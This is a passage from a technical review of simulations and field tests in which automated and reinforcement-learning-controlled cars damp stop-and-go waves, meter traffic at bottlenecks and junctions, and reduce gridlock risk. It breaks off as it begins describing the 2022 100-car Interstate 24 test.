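Stern and colleagues also designed a controller called PI with saturation, which doesn't need an operator to supply the desired speed. It averages the car's past speed to estimate the speed at which traffic would flow evenly, and adds a catch-up speed when the gap ahead is long. It then blends this target with the leader's speed and its own previous command, so that the command changes gradually.

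This estimate works especially well on a ring, where all cars complete the same number of laps, so the automated car's average speed over a few minutes is also the average speed of all the cars. On an open road, its past speed reflects the traffic it has already driven through, which may differ from the traffic ahead.

Real drivers also react with a delay, which many simulations leave out. *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (2025) simulated IDM drivers with and without a reaction delay, on a ring with 10 metres of road per car. FollowerStopper kept a spacing longer than 10 metres and used it to absorb the waves, and the response was similar with and without the delay.

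### Why control is easier on a ring

An automated car on a ring can remove most of a wave because it meets the same wave repeatedly. With 22 cars on 260 metres, the cars in the EnduRL simulations would drive forwards at about 17 km/h in even traffic and a wave would travel backwards at about 18 km/h, so they would meet every 27 seconds. Poudel and colleagues measured a 47% reduction in a slowdown for the Flow-type policy. If the automated car achieved this at each meeting and the human drivers did not enlarge the slowdown in between, only 8% of it would be left after four meetings, in less than two minutes. On a straight road, the car would meet the slowdown once, and 53% of it would travel on to the drivers behind.

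A ring also hides the drawbacks of a long gap, because no other car can cut into it. The ring's length limits how far an automated car that drives too slowly can fall behind the car ahead. On an open road, the same policy could let the gap keep growing, and a queue would form behind the automated car.

One target speed is right for a whole run on a ring because the number of cars never changes, but on an open road the right speed depends on conditions downstream. Kreidieh and colleagues therefore matched their automated cars' desired speed to the traffic ahead. They took the idea from ramp metering, in which signals on the on-ramps limit how many cars can join a motorway. Automated cars that drive at about the speed of the outflow hold back the traffic behind them in a similar way, so fewer cars reach the congested stretch at once.

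*Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control for Dissipating Stop-and-Go Waves* (2022) describes tests of a controller that does not use reinforcement learning, with miniature cars on a ring and on a "straight road". In the ring test, the cars drove round a circle 6.77 metres in circumference, and after some time one of them switched to automatic control. The "straight-road" test used a closed track with four bends, but the six cars drove in a line with a head vehicle. The track counts as an open road because the head vehicle can keep sending new disturbances down the line. On a ring, every car follows another car, and all disturbances come from the cars themselves.

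### An open lane with a recorded leader

Jiang and colleagues trained and tested their policy on a simulated straight lane 70 km long. The first car followed speed profiles from highD, a set of vehicle tracks taken from drone footage of German highways. They kept only congested drives, in which the car never exceeded 18 m/s and the standard deviation of its speed was more than 2 m/s. They joined these drives end to end, with gentle speed changes of 0.2 m/s² in between. The RL vehicle came second, followed by eight simulated human drivers.

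For comparison, they repeated the simulation with a human driver in second place. The table shows how much each car's speed varied, measured as a standard deviation over a short moving window and averaged over the drive:

| Place in line | With an RL vehicle in second place | Human drivers only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (recorded leader) | 0.34 | 0.34 | – |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.58 | −54% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.76 | −28% |
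| 4 | 0.70 | 0.83 | −16% |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.95 | −11% |
| 7 | 0.92 | 1.00 | −8% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.11 | −14% |

The RL vehicle's speed varied less than its leader's, but the speed of the car directly behind it varied twice as much as the RL vehicle's and more than the leader's. The tenth car's speed varied as much as the sixth car's did when all the drivers were human. In this simulation, one RL vehicle therefore delayed the growth of the wave by about four cars but did not stop it. The simulated human drivers followed a modified version of the Krauss model, which in its usual form adds random hesitation, so part of the growth behind the RL vehicle may be new random variation rather than the leader's wave.

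The RL vehicle kept an average gap of about 50 metres, with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The policy learned this distance in training, as the reward did not specify it. Since the recorded leader never exceeded 18 m/s, a 50-metre gap means a time gap of at least 2.8 seconds on average, well above what human drivers kept in the earlier capacity studies. The RL vehicle still had the same average speed over the journey as a human driver, because the leader sets the average speed of everyone behind it.

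The single-lane simulation does not show how such a gap would affect other traffic. No other driver could enter the gap, and no traffic followed the tenth car, so a longer line of cars delayed nobody. Jiang and colleagues propose testing several RL vehicles and a road with more than one lane.

Jang and colleagues describe a 2021 test of RL vehicles on a multi-lane road, which a team that included Lichtlé ran in a calibrated SUMO model of Interstate 210 in California. A low speed limit at the end of the road produced waves. Of the vehicles, 10% were automated, and each of these observed only its own speed, its leader's speed and the gap. With the limit at 5 m/s, average fuel use fell by 25% without a loss of throughput. The policy also saved more fuel than FollowerStopper, which had been given the correct speed.

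The team then changed the speed limit without retraining the policy. At each new limit, the policy performed about as well as a FollowerStopper set to that limit, even though the policy was not given the limit. This is evidence that a policy can infer the speed of congested traffic from its leader's behaviour. But the simulated drivers all came from one string-unstable model, and the behaviour of real leaders may be harder to interpret.

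### Replaying Interstate 24

The Interstate 24 project replayed drives that an instrumented car had recorded on a 14.5 km stretch near Nashville. This avoided the extensive calibration a full motorway model needs and the time it takes to simulate thousands of vehicles. The waves ahead of the first RL vehicle come from the recorded drives, while the drivers behind it are simulated with the IDM.

Lichtlé and colleagues tested their acceleration policy on six recordings not used in training. Each test had 200 vehicles behind the recorded leader. At a penetration rate of 4%, eight of these were RL vehicles, each followed by 24 human-driven vehicles. The table gives the increase in miles per gallon for all 200 vehicles, compared with having only human drivers. The last row averages the six recordings.

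| Recorded drive | 4% | 4%, with lane changes | 10% | 10%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free flow) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

Lichtlé and colleagues report fuel savings of over 15% on drives with many waves when 4% of vehicles are RL-controlled. Two of the six recordings reached that level without lane changes, but only one did when lane changes were included. The percentage increase in miles per gallon is also larger than the percentage of fuel saved, since 20% more miles per gallon means 17% less fuel. Using two and a half times as many RL vehicles raised the average gain by only about half, probably because the extra vehicles met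 waves that others had already weakened.

Lichtlé and colleagues fitted a lane-change model to Interstate 24 data. At each time step, a car may cut in ahead of any vehicle, with a probability that depends on the gap and the leader's speed, and the leader may also leave the lane. On drive 5, adding lane changes halved the gain at 4% penetration, probably because cars that cut in filled the gaps ahead of the RL vehicles.

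The RL vehicles' long gaps lowered throughput, although it recovered somewhat when drivers changed lanes to fill them. On drive 6, with 4% RL vehicles and lane changes, miles per gallon rose 15.4% and throughput fell 5%. That tradeoff may be worthwhile on a road with spare capacity, but on a full road the lost throughput would cause a queue to grow. The simulation cannot show this because it has a fixed number of cars.

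Jang and colleagues tracked waves through a similar line of 200 vehicles, 5% of them RL vehicles. Each RL vehicle was followed by 19 human drivers. The lead vehicle, which followed a recorded drive, stopped completely after about 300 seconds. The RL vehicles behind it kept moving, and each varied its speed less than the RL vehicle before it. RL vehicles farther back also kept shorter average gaps, because those ahead had already smoothed the traffic and left them smaller waves to absorb. Fuel economy rose by 12.67% over the whole line.

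Trajectory replay is also limited because the recorded leader drives the same way whatever happens behind it. This is realistic for a single lane, but it fixes the traffic downstream. Replay therefore can't show whether smoother driving would keep a bottleneck ahead from breaking down, or whether RL vehicles would do harm by reaching it too slowly.

### How the Interstate 24 candidates scored

The project used replay to choose which controller to put on the highway. Jang and colleagues compared their RL policies with several versions of Microaccel, a controller designed without reinforcement learning, with controlled vehicles making up 4% of traffic. They tested each candidate with two versions of the speed planner, and the ranges below cover both. The combined controller switches from the low-speed policy to the high-speed policy at 60 miles per hour.

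| Traffic | Controller | Fuel per mile | Throughput | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Low-speed policy | −6.7% to −8.2% | +14.3% to +14.7% | +8.1% to +8.7% |
| Bottleneck | Microaccel F | −1.1% to −1.3% | +12.4% to +13.2% | +3.2% to +3.4% |
| Bottleneck | Combined | −2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Shockwave | Low-speed policy | −18.5% to −23.2% | +2.0% to +2.8% | −1.7% to −2.2% |
| Shockwave | Microaccel F | −12.2% to −14.9% | +0.3% to +1.0% | +0.4% |
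| Shockwave | Combined | −17.5% to −23.0% | +1.7% to +2.7% | −2.1% to −2.3% |
| Free flow | Low-speed policy | −25.1% to −29.5% | +1.4% to +2.4% | −27.5% to −34.3% |
| Free flow | Microaccel F | −15.7% to −15.8% | +0.3% to +0.6% | −15.2% to −15.4% |
| Free flow | Combined | 0% to +0.2% | +1.5% to +1.6% | +0.3% to +0.4% |

Jang and colleagues call the first column of results a gain in fuel economy, but the percentages show how much less fuel was used per mile. The low-speed policy raised miles per gallon by 23% to 30% in the shockwave.

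The combined controller, which switched between the low-speed and high-speed policies, no longer slowed traffic in free flow, but it saved no fuel there. In the shockwave it kept nearly all the savings. At the bottleneck it saved less than half as much fuel as the low-speed policy alone. Parts of that drive may have been fast enough for the high-speed policy to take over, and that policy saved only 0.9% at the bottleneck.

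The throughput figures are less reliable. At the bottleneck, four controllers with different fuel economy all had a throughput of exactly 593.81 vehicles per hour, so the measurement must be coarse. Throughput also rose by 9% to 15% with nearly every controller, even the high-speed policy, which otherwise had little effect. This suggests that much of the gain came from the set-up rather than the controllers. In free flow, the low-speed policy cut speed by about a third, yet throughput rose slightly. Since flow is density times speed, density would have had to rise by about 50%, presumably because cars bunched up behind the RL vehicles.

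The simulations also used only one recorded leader for each traffic type, and the fuel savings depend heavily on the recording. On a congested Interstate 24 recording that Jang and colleagues show separately, the combined controller raised miles per gallon by 9.1%, compared with 21% to 30% in the shockwave.

### Rings with harsher drivers

Standard simulated drivers accelerate and brake much more gently than real ones. Poudel and colleagues extracted 172,000 accelerations of cars following other vehicles from I-24 MOTION, a set of vehicle tracks from Interstate 24. Of these accelerations, 68% were between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², and the rest extended to 3 m/s² in both directions. IDM drivers with random noise had 92% of their accelerations in the ±0.5 m/s² range.

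The EnduRL simulations therefore interrupt the IDM with sudden accelerations and braking. Each simulated human driver gets 10 to 30 of these disturbances in six minutes. The strength of each is random, with all values between −3 and 3 m/s² equally likely. In the recordings, strong accelerations were rarer than weak ones. But five out of six simulated disturbances are stronger than 0.5 m/s², so the simulated drivers probably brake and accelerate hard more often than real ones.

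Poudel and colleagues then trained their own policies with proximal policy optimisation, the same algorithm the Interstate 24 project used. A separate network, the congestion classifier, uses data on the cars up to 50 metres ahead to predict whether congestion will form or clear within the next ten time steps. If the gaps ahead shrink from one car to the next, for example, congestion is forming. The policy receives this prediction as an input, and the reward uses it to penalise accelerating into congestion and braking as it clears.

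The policies were tested on a ring with 22 cars at 85 cars per kilometre, close to the density in Stern's experiment. Each controller had time to calm the traffic before the disturbances began. When more than 5% of the cars were automated, the automated cars drove one behind the other. The comparison included linear ACC with a one-second time gap and bilateral control, in which a car reacts to the vehicle behind it as well as the one ahead. The table gives throughput in vehicles per hour, averaged over five runs. With human drivers only, throughput was 986 vehicles per hour.

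| Controller | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | 1,214 | 1,318 | 1,346 | 1,128 |
| PI with saturation | 1,260 | 1,296 | 1,284 | 1,324 |
| Bilateral control | 1,046 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,382 |
| Linear ACC | 1,036 | 1,148 | 1,444 | 1,454 |
| Earlier policy of the Flow type | 1,060 | 654 | 338 | 280 |
| EnduRL efficiency policy | 1,272 | 1,378 | 1,448 | 1,524 |

If traffic flowed evenly at this density, the IDM drivers would drive at about 4.8 m/s, giving a flow of about 1,460 vehicles per hour. Waves and disturbances therefore reduce the human drivers' flow by about a third. With the EnduRL policy controlling 60% of the vehicles, flow exceeded 1,460 vehicles per hour, which is possible only because its cars followed more closely than people do.

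The earlier policy did worse than human drivers alone at every penetration rate from 20% up. At 40%, traffic moved at 1.1 m/s, a walking pace. Poudel and colleagues do not explain the slowdown, but a lack of space is a plausible cause. Human drivers need about 8 metres each at that speed, which would leave about 17 metres for each of the nine automated cars. If the policy learned to keep a long gap as the only automated car on the ring, all nine cars would try to keep that same gap. A policy that works at one penetration rate can be harmful at another unless its designers train it for both.

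Poudel and colleagues trained two policies, one for efficiency and one for safety and stability. Their summary lists both under one name, but no single car achieved all the published gains. The efficiency policy produced the throughput gains. When 5% of vehicles were automated, the safety policy raised the shortest time to collision from 1.25 to 5.07 seconds, above the 4 seconds they treat as critical. It also removed 91% of a sudden slowdown before the slowdown reached the driver behind, compared with 54% for FollowerStopper.

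The two policies also did well on a road that narrows from eight lanes to four and then to two, with 3,600 vehicles per hour arriving. When 5% of vehicles were automated, the efficiency policy, whose reward had no term for fuel, raised throughput from 1,652 to 2,086 vehicles per hour but lowered fuel economy by 31%. At 40%, throughput was 42% higher and fuel economy 45% lower than with human drivers only.

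### The choice of simulated drivers

*CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024) repeated the ring test with a different model of human drivers. When a driver is less than 5 metres from the car ahead, a small network trained to imitate the recorded drivers chooses the acceleration. At longer distances, the simulator still draws random disturbances. This table compares throughput at 5% penetration in the two sets of simulations. The CARL figures are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations.

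| Controller | EnduRL drivers | CARL drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | 986 | 988 ± 10 |
| FollowerStopper | 1,214 | 1,283 ± 42 |
| PI with saturation | 1,260 | 1,343 ± 63 |
| Earlier policy of the Flow type | 1,060 | 1,048 ± 82 |
| Poudel and colleagues' efficiency policy | 1,272 | 1,242 ± 51 |

The new policy had the highest throughput with the EnduRL drivers, but both hand-written controllers beat it with the CARL drivers. The policy also differed slightly between the two simulations, so the drivers may not account for the whole change. Even so, a modest revision of the simulation reversed the ranking, while human drivers alone scored almost the same in both. A driver model can therefore reproduce the flow of ordinary traffic correctly and still give a misleading comparison between controllers.

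The ranking also depends on whether there are disturbances. On the CARL ring with undisturbed IDM drivers, the earlier policy was the fastest at 4.88 m/s, followed by the new efficiency policy at 4.37 m/s and the safety policy at 3.48 m/s. During 30 minutes of disturbances, the efficiency policy was the fastest at 3.95 m/s, while the earlier policy fell to 3.35 m/s and the safety policy to 3.31 m/s. At that speed, the safety policy's throughput was about 1,010 vehicles per hour, barely more than with human drivers only.

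Two IDM simulations can also differ in how much instability a controller has to correct. The drivers in EnduRL and CARL keep a one-second time gap and accelerate less strongly than the simulated Interstate 24 drivers. Under the gain formula for small disturbances, their highest gain per car is about 1.03 at the ring's density, compared with 1.01 for the Interstate 24 drivers at similar speeds. Over 21 cars, the worst oscillation grows by 90% with the EnduRL and CARL drivers and by 22% with the Interstate 24 drivers. Benefits measured in the two simulators are therefore not directly comparable.

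Rahmani and colleagues list several requirements that existing surveys of traffic simulation neglect, including that a driver model should remain valid when traffic changes in ways the recordings did not include, and that it should stay stable over long simulations, where small errors build up. They also distinguish open-loop models, which produce a whole path from one starting observation, from closed-loop models, which observe the traffic again at every step and react. A replayed leader is open-loop, and the IDM drivers behind it are closed-loop.

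The requirement about intervention is the hardest to meet here, because adding an RL vehicle is itself the intervention. EnduRL and CARL use Interstate 24 recordings of drivers following ordinary traffic, which do not show how those drivers would have driven behind a car that keeps a 50-metre gap.

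## Bottlenecks, merges and junctions

Most motorway jams begin at bottlenecks, where a road can carry less traffic than the road leading up to it. Rings and replayed single lanes do not include bottlenecks. A few controlled cars can raise throughput at a bottleneck by briefly holding back the drivers behind them on the approach.

### The capacity drop

When cars arrive at a bottleneck at a rate below its capacity, they leave as fast as they arrive. When the arrival rate slightly exceeds capacity, a queue forms and the outflow falls below that capacity. Because of this capacity drop, the queue persists until the arrival rate falls below the reduced outflow.

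Flow may fall because drivers who speed up out of a jam overestimate the space they need, which lengthens the gaps towards the front of the queue. This explanation comes from asymmetric driving theory, which Poudel and colleagues used to design their congestion classifier.

Estimates of the drop differ. Treiber and colleagues put it at around 20%, while LibreTexts' *Queueing and Traffic Flow* gives a range of 0% to 8%. The field study *Capacity drop* reports that the size of the drop depends on local conditions, and that more cars per hour leave a queue when the queue moves faster.

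The size of the capacity drop limits how much any controller can increase outflow by preventing the queue. If a queue reduces outflow by a fraction d of capacity, keeping outflow at capacity raises it by d/(1 − d) relative to the queued state. An 8% drop allows a gain of about 9%, and a 20% drop allows a gain of 25%.

### Cars that work like ramp meters

A controlled car can act like a ramp-metering signal by slowing or stopping before the bottleneck, which makes the drivers behind it in its lane wait.

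Suppose a bottleneck has a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour and a capacity drop of 10%. Vehicles arrive at 2,200 per hour for one hour, then at 1,500 per hour. Without control, a queue forms and the outflow falls to 1,800 vehicles per hour. With metering, controlled cars let 1,950 vehicles per hour through, just below capacity, and the rest wait upstream.

| | No control | Metering |
|---|---|---|
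| Outflow while cars are waiting (vehicles/h) | 1,800 | 1,950 |
| Cars waiting after one hour | 400 | 250 |
| Time to clear them after the peak | 80 min | 33 min |
| Total waiting time (vehicle-hours) | 467 | 194 |

Metering raises outflow by 8% but cuts waiting by 58%. The queue grows by the difference between arrivals and outflow, which is small even without metering, so a modest rise in outflow removes much of that difference. If 5% of cars are automated, each one leads 19 human drivers on average, so letting through 1,950 vehicles per hour means releasing one group of 20 every 37 seconds.

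A metering car temporarily reduces the flow into a bottleneck to keep density there below the critical value, whereas a wave-damping car reduces the speed swings of the drivers behind it and can leave the average flow unchanged. The benefit of metering depends on the capacity drop, without which it would only move the queue upstream. Metering can also make drivers stop and start more often, so it may raise fuel use as well as throughput.

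The two mechanisms can still complement each other. A stop-and-go wave that reaches a nearly full bottleneck can trigger a breakdown, and damping the wave might prevent that breakdown.

### Learning when to enter a bottleneck

Early work on these problems used the Flow framework. In *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2018), Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues released four standard test problems, with code and preliminary results, so that researchers could compare learning algorithms on the same roads. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two typical layouts. In the figure eight, 14 vehicles, one of them automated, drive round a closed loop that crosses itself at a junction. In the bottleneck, four lanes merge into two and then into one, and vehicles may not change lanes.

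Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, studied a bottleneck with the same sequence of lanes. It is a scaled-down model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge after the toll booths, where 15 lanes narrow to 8 and then to 5. Without control, traffic flowed freely when fewer than about 2,300 vehicles arrived per hour. Above 2,500, a queue was almost certain, and outflow was about 1,550 vehicles per hour. This simulated capacity drop of about a third is much larger than the field estimates, so the simulation leaves more room for improvement than most real bottlenecks.

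Every RL vehicle used the same policy and chose its own acceleration every 2.5 seconds on the stretch just before the merges. All RL vehicles shared a reward equal to the number of vehicles that had just left the bottleneck. But an RL vehicle stopped receiving this reward once it left the road, which gave it an incentive to stay.

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the problem with two cars waiting at the entrance. If both enter, they cause congestion and each receives a reward of 1. If only one enters, traffic flows well, but that car receives 0 because it has left the road, while the one that waited receives 2. If both wait, both receive 0. A car that expects the other to wait gains nothing by entering, so both may wait forever. Vinitsky and colleagues solved this by sending cars that left the road back to its start during training, but not during testing.

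They compared the policies with traffic with no control and with ALINEA, a standard rule for ramp-metering signals. Every 30 seconds, ALINEA updates the permitted inflow q:

new q = old q + K × (n_crit − n)

Here n is the recent average number of vehicles in the bottleneck, n_crit is the desired number and K sets how strongly the signal reacts. Each green phase lasts 4 seconds and lets two cars per lane through. For an inflow of 2,000 vehicles per hour on four lanes, the signal therefore turns green every 14.4 seconds. Vinitsky and colleagues also wrote a version in which automated cars wait at the entrance by the same rule.

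The next table gives the outflow for an inflow of 3,500 vehicles per hour, in the same unit. All three sets of inputs include the number of vehicles in the bottleneck, which a car would need roadside sensors to measure.

| Automated share | Basic inputs | Basic inputs and average speeds | Radar view of nearby cars and average speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,803 | 1,813 | 1,817 |
| 10% | 1,829 | 1,863 | 1,888 |
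| 20% | 1,811 | 1,897 | 1,980 |
| 40% | 1,878 | 1,910 | 2,034 |

The lowest penetration rate tested, 5%, already produced a gain, so gains begin at or below that rate. The last column shows gains of 17% to 31% over the uncontrolled 1,550, slightly less than the 20% to 33% in the paper's summary. The learned policies all beat the hand-written rule for automated cars. At 40% penetration the best one only matched the traffic signal, so its advantage is that it doesn't require installing signals.

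These figures also come from the best training runs, because Vinitsky and colleagues trained with 35 random starting points for each setting and kept the policy that scored highest. Training became very unstable at 40% penetration, because every car's policy keeps changing while the others learn from its behaviour. *Optimizing Highway Traffic Flow in Mixed Autonomy* (2025) instead uses multi-agent truncated rollout, in which the controller simulates a short way ahead to choose the cars' actions.

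Vinitsky and colleagues also removed all information about the bottleneck, so the cars could observe only nearby vehicles. At 10% penetration, outflow fell by about 100 vehicles per hour but stayed well above the uncontrolled level. They could not establish how the cars judged the state of the bottleneck, though a stopped car ahead is one possible clue.

### Why the penetration rate changes the right strategy

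At a low penetration rate, each RL vehicle leads a long group of human drivers, so it can only admit cars in large batches. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a bottleneck that breaks down when more than 11 vehicles enter. At 10% penetration, an RL vehicle and its followers form a group of 10, so a second group must wait until the first is almost through. At 20%, two groups of five can enter together.

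A policy trained at 10% is therefore too cautious at 40%, and one trained at 40% may not be cautious enough at 10%. In their tests, the policy trained at 10% did much worse at 40% than one trained for that rate. A single policy with the radar view, trained with a new penetration rate between 5% and 40% for each drive, delivered about 1,850 vehicles per hour at every rate. This approach gives up some throughput at high rates, but it works without knowing how many automated cars are on the road.

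Lane changes weaken metering more. Vinitsky and colleagues trained with lane changes disabled. When they allowed them in a test, outflow fell sharply at low penetration rates because drivers moved into whichever lane an RL vehicle had just released. At higher rates, another RL vehicle soon reached the front of that lane, and the loss was smaller. Preliminary training with lane changes allowed gave no strong results. They suggest painting lines that forbid lane changes before the bottleneck, which would be cheap. They note that cars in the simulator change lanes instantly, which may exaggerate the problem.

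Poudel and colleagues also raised throughput at a simulated bottleneck with only 5% automated vehicles, but that bottleneck was severe too. Without control, it carried 826 vehicles per hour per lane, less than half as many as a normal motorway lane.

### Cooperative merging

Controlled cars can also raise speeds at a merge by changing lanes early and letting others in. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, trained RL vehicles to do this on a 1.3 km road with one section that loses 25% of its lanes and another that loses 50%. At each step, an RL vehicle chooses whether to keep its lane and speed, change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, or brake. A hand-written safety layer can cancel a lane change or force the car to brake.

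The training method is a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. The value network's input covers all the traffic, while each car's observations include the six nearest vehicles and averages for each lane. Separate parts of the network process automated and human-driven neighbours, because automated cars share their latest decisions, but the network has to infer human drivers' intentions from their movements.

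Part of the reward averages the scores of individual cars, with more weight on cars with low scores. A car with score r has a weight proportional to exp(−r/τ). If one car scores −1 and another scores 0, the worse car has 62% of the weight at τ = 2 and nearly all of it at τ = 0.05. Liu and colleagues lowered τ from 2 to 0.05 over the first half of training, so that the cars learned basic driving before the training concentrated on the hardest merges.

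The study compared the policy with traffic with only human drivers, and with traffic in which rule-based cars used cooperative adaptive cruise control, which lets cars exchange data. It did not test ramp metering. The table gives average speeds in m/s.

| Lanes lost | Cars | Automated share | Human drivers only | Cooperative cruise control | RL vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 40% | 16.08 | 17.05 | 19.04 |
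| 25% | 30 | 30% | 15.24 | 16.77 | 18.48 |
| 25% | 40 | 20% | 15.03 | 14.52 | 17.24 |
| 50% | 30 | 30% | 9.25 | 10.51 | 14.37 |
| 50% | 40 | 20% | 8.40 | 10.49 | 12.68 |

The RL vehicles helped most where the road narrowed most. At the 50% reduction with 40 cars, they also cut the rate of safety-critical events, such as near-collisions and emergency braking, from 19% to about 9%, but with 30 cars the rate stayed at 20%.

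Liu and colleagues conclude that throughput improved, but they report speeds rather than flows. Each test had only 20 to 40 cars and no continuing stream of arrivals, so the simulation cannot show whether the RL vehicles would prevent a capacity drop during rush hour. The speed gain is therefore weaker evidence about throughput than the earlier Bay Bridge results, although Liu and colleagues did allow lane changes and tested several mixes of aggressive and cautious drivers.

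### Junctions without signals

At a junction, streams of traffic take turns using the same piece of road. An automated car at the front of a lane can act as a traffic light for the cars behind it by stopping or driving on. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Autonomy Intersections*, Yan and Wu (2021) tested whether RL vehicles would learn to do this without being taught to imitate a signal.

The simulated junctions connected single-lane roads and had no signals or turning traffic. Between 400 and 1,000 vehicles per hour arrived in each lane. Every RL vehicle used the same policy, which chose whether to accelerate, hold speed or brake. The policy received the speed of the vehicle's own group of cars and its distance to the junction, and the same information for the nearest groups in the other lanes. The reward was the number of vehicles that left the network, minus five for each collision.

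The RL vehicles learned to behave much like traffic signals. They stopped each lane in turn while a group of cars from the other crossed. Larger groups crossed from the busier lane, as they would under a well-timed signal.

For comparison, Yan and Wu searched for the signal timing that gave the highest outflow for each combination of arrival rates. They removed the yellow phase and the all-red pause, so this signal was better than any real one could be. Where two streams crossed, RL vehicles came close to its outflow at penetration rates of 33% and 50%, with the best results at 33% and worse results at 10% and 15%. At 100%, up to 30 cars had to coordinate, which probably made the problem harder to learn. Where four streams met, 50% worked clearly better than 33%.

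Junctions need a larger share of automated cars than bottlenecks, partly because of how often those cars arrive. At 700 vehicles per hour in each lane, a car arrives every 5 seconds. If 10% of cars are automated and evenly spaced, an automated car arrives in each lane only every 51 seconds, and until it does, nothing holds back traffic in a lane that should stop. The best signal with equal phases in Yan and Wu's tests switched every 25 seconds. At 33%, an automated car arrives every 15 seconds, which is more often than that signal switched.

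Poudel and colleagues write that earlier techniques reduced congestion at junctions, at bottlenecks and in large networks with as few as 5% automated vehicles. This is consistent with Yan and Wu, because reducing congestion is a lower standard than matching a perfectly timed signal.

Yan and Wu also applied policies trained on two junctions to a grid of nine without further training. The policies and the signals both performed somewhat worse there, but the policies still did better than the ordinary signal timings. *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also aims for a method that does not depend on road layout. Yan and Wu see their method as a step towards controlling signals and vehicles together, not as a replacement for signals. They did not measure fuel use, which the policy may increase because it switches abruptly between three accelerations.

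### What the controllers need from other drivers

In all of these simulations, human drivers wait because an automated car is in the way, not because they are told to, so the results depend on whether drivers can get round it.

| Study | Lane changes | What the RL vehicles know | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Disabled in training, allowed in one test | Nearby cars and, in most versions, conditions in the bottleneck | Stay behind an RL vehicle that stops |
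| Liu, Cai and colleagues | Allowed | Nearby cars, lane averages and decisions of automated neighbours | Three driving styles, with the simulator's standard lane-change model |
| Yan and Wu | None, single lanes without turns | Nearest groups of cars in every lane at the junction | Wait behind an RL vehicle even without a red light |

Real drivers may be less patient than simulated ones. Yan and Wu expect drivers to change their behaviour when automated cars "shepherd" them, especially at a junction without signals. A slow automated car is also a moving bottleneck that drivers in the next lane can overtake. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that people could take part deliberately, for example by using a phone app to follow the same waiting rule.

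### Gridlock in a city network

In a city, a queue at one junction can block the junction behind it. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of gridlock risks in mixed traffic flow*, simulated this on part of Shenzhen's road network, with 524 one-way links and 38 junctions with signals. Their automated cars use cooperative adaptive cruise control rather than RL. A fixed formula adjusts each car's speed according to the error in the gap and how quickly that error is changing. The automated cars keep a time gap of 0.6 seconds, while the simulated human drivers keep 1.8 seconds.

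Liu and colleagues counted a run as gridlocked if at least one junction stayed slow, full and almost blocked for a whole signal cycle of 90 seconds. They do not mean that the entire network stopped. They ran each case 30 times for two simulated hours:

| Automated share | Runs with gridlock | Probability | Median time of first gridlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 0.93 | 3,525 s |
| 20% | 30 | 1.00 | 4,147 s |
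| 40% | 25 | 0.83 | 4,392 s |
| 60% | 19 | 0.63 | 4,505 s |
| 80% | 6 | 0.20 | 4,879 s |
| 100% | 5 | 0.17 | 4,759 s |

Below 60%, the risk changes little, and the difference between 0% and 20% could be due to chance. The largest improvement comes between 60% and 80%. On a simplified network without residential streets, the probability was lower even with only human drivers (0.57), and it fell to 0.07 at 80%. A model that leaves out small streets can therefore underestimate the risk.

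The improvement probably comes largely from closer following. At 36 km/h, with 7 metres of road per standing car, a time gap of 1.8 seconds allows 1,440 vehicles per hour and a gap of 0.6 seconds allows about 2,770. Cooperative cruise control would therefore nearly double the flow in a moving lane, but one run in six still ended in gridlock, which suggests that blocked junctions limit the network more than following distance does.

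Traffic demand was also close to a tipping point. With human drivers only, Liu and colleagues found gridlock in none of 30 runs when they cut demand by 4%, and in all 30 when they raised it by 2%. The 4% cut did more to prevent gridlock than replacing every human driver. The reported probabilities apply to this narrow range of demand and to fixed routes, which kept vehicles from driving round a blocked junction.

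*Comprehensive Evaluation of the Impacts of Mixed Traffic Conditions on Urban Networks* (2025) also finds that large benefits in cities require many automated vehicles. When efficiency, emissions and safety were evaluated together, traffic with only human drivers did best until the automated share passed 60% in one network and 75% in another. Aggressive driving improved traffic efficiency and reduced emissions but created safety risks, particularly when the automated share was low.

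## The 100-car test on Interstate 24

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium sent about 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to test whether the cars could smooth stop-and-go waves among ordinary drivers. The consortium included researchers from UC Berkeley, Vanderbilt, Temple and Rutgers-Camden, and engineers from General Motors, Nissan and Toyota. They named the test the MegaVanderTest.

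### Cars, drivers and routes

The fleet was a mix of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists these models and reports that 97 of the 100 cars ran the learned policy that changes ACC settings. The Toyotas accepted acceleration commands, so the team could run other controllers on them. Jang and colleagues instead write that the policy ran on 100 Nissan Rogues, and Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) gives the same figure.

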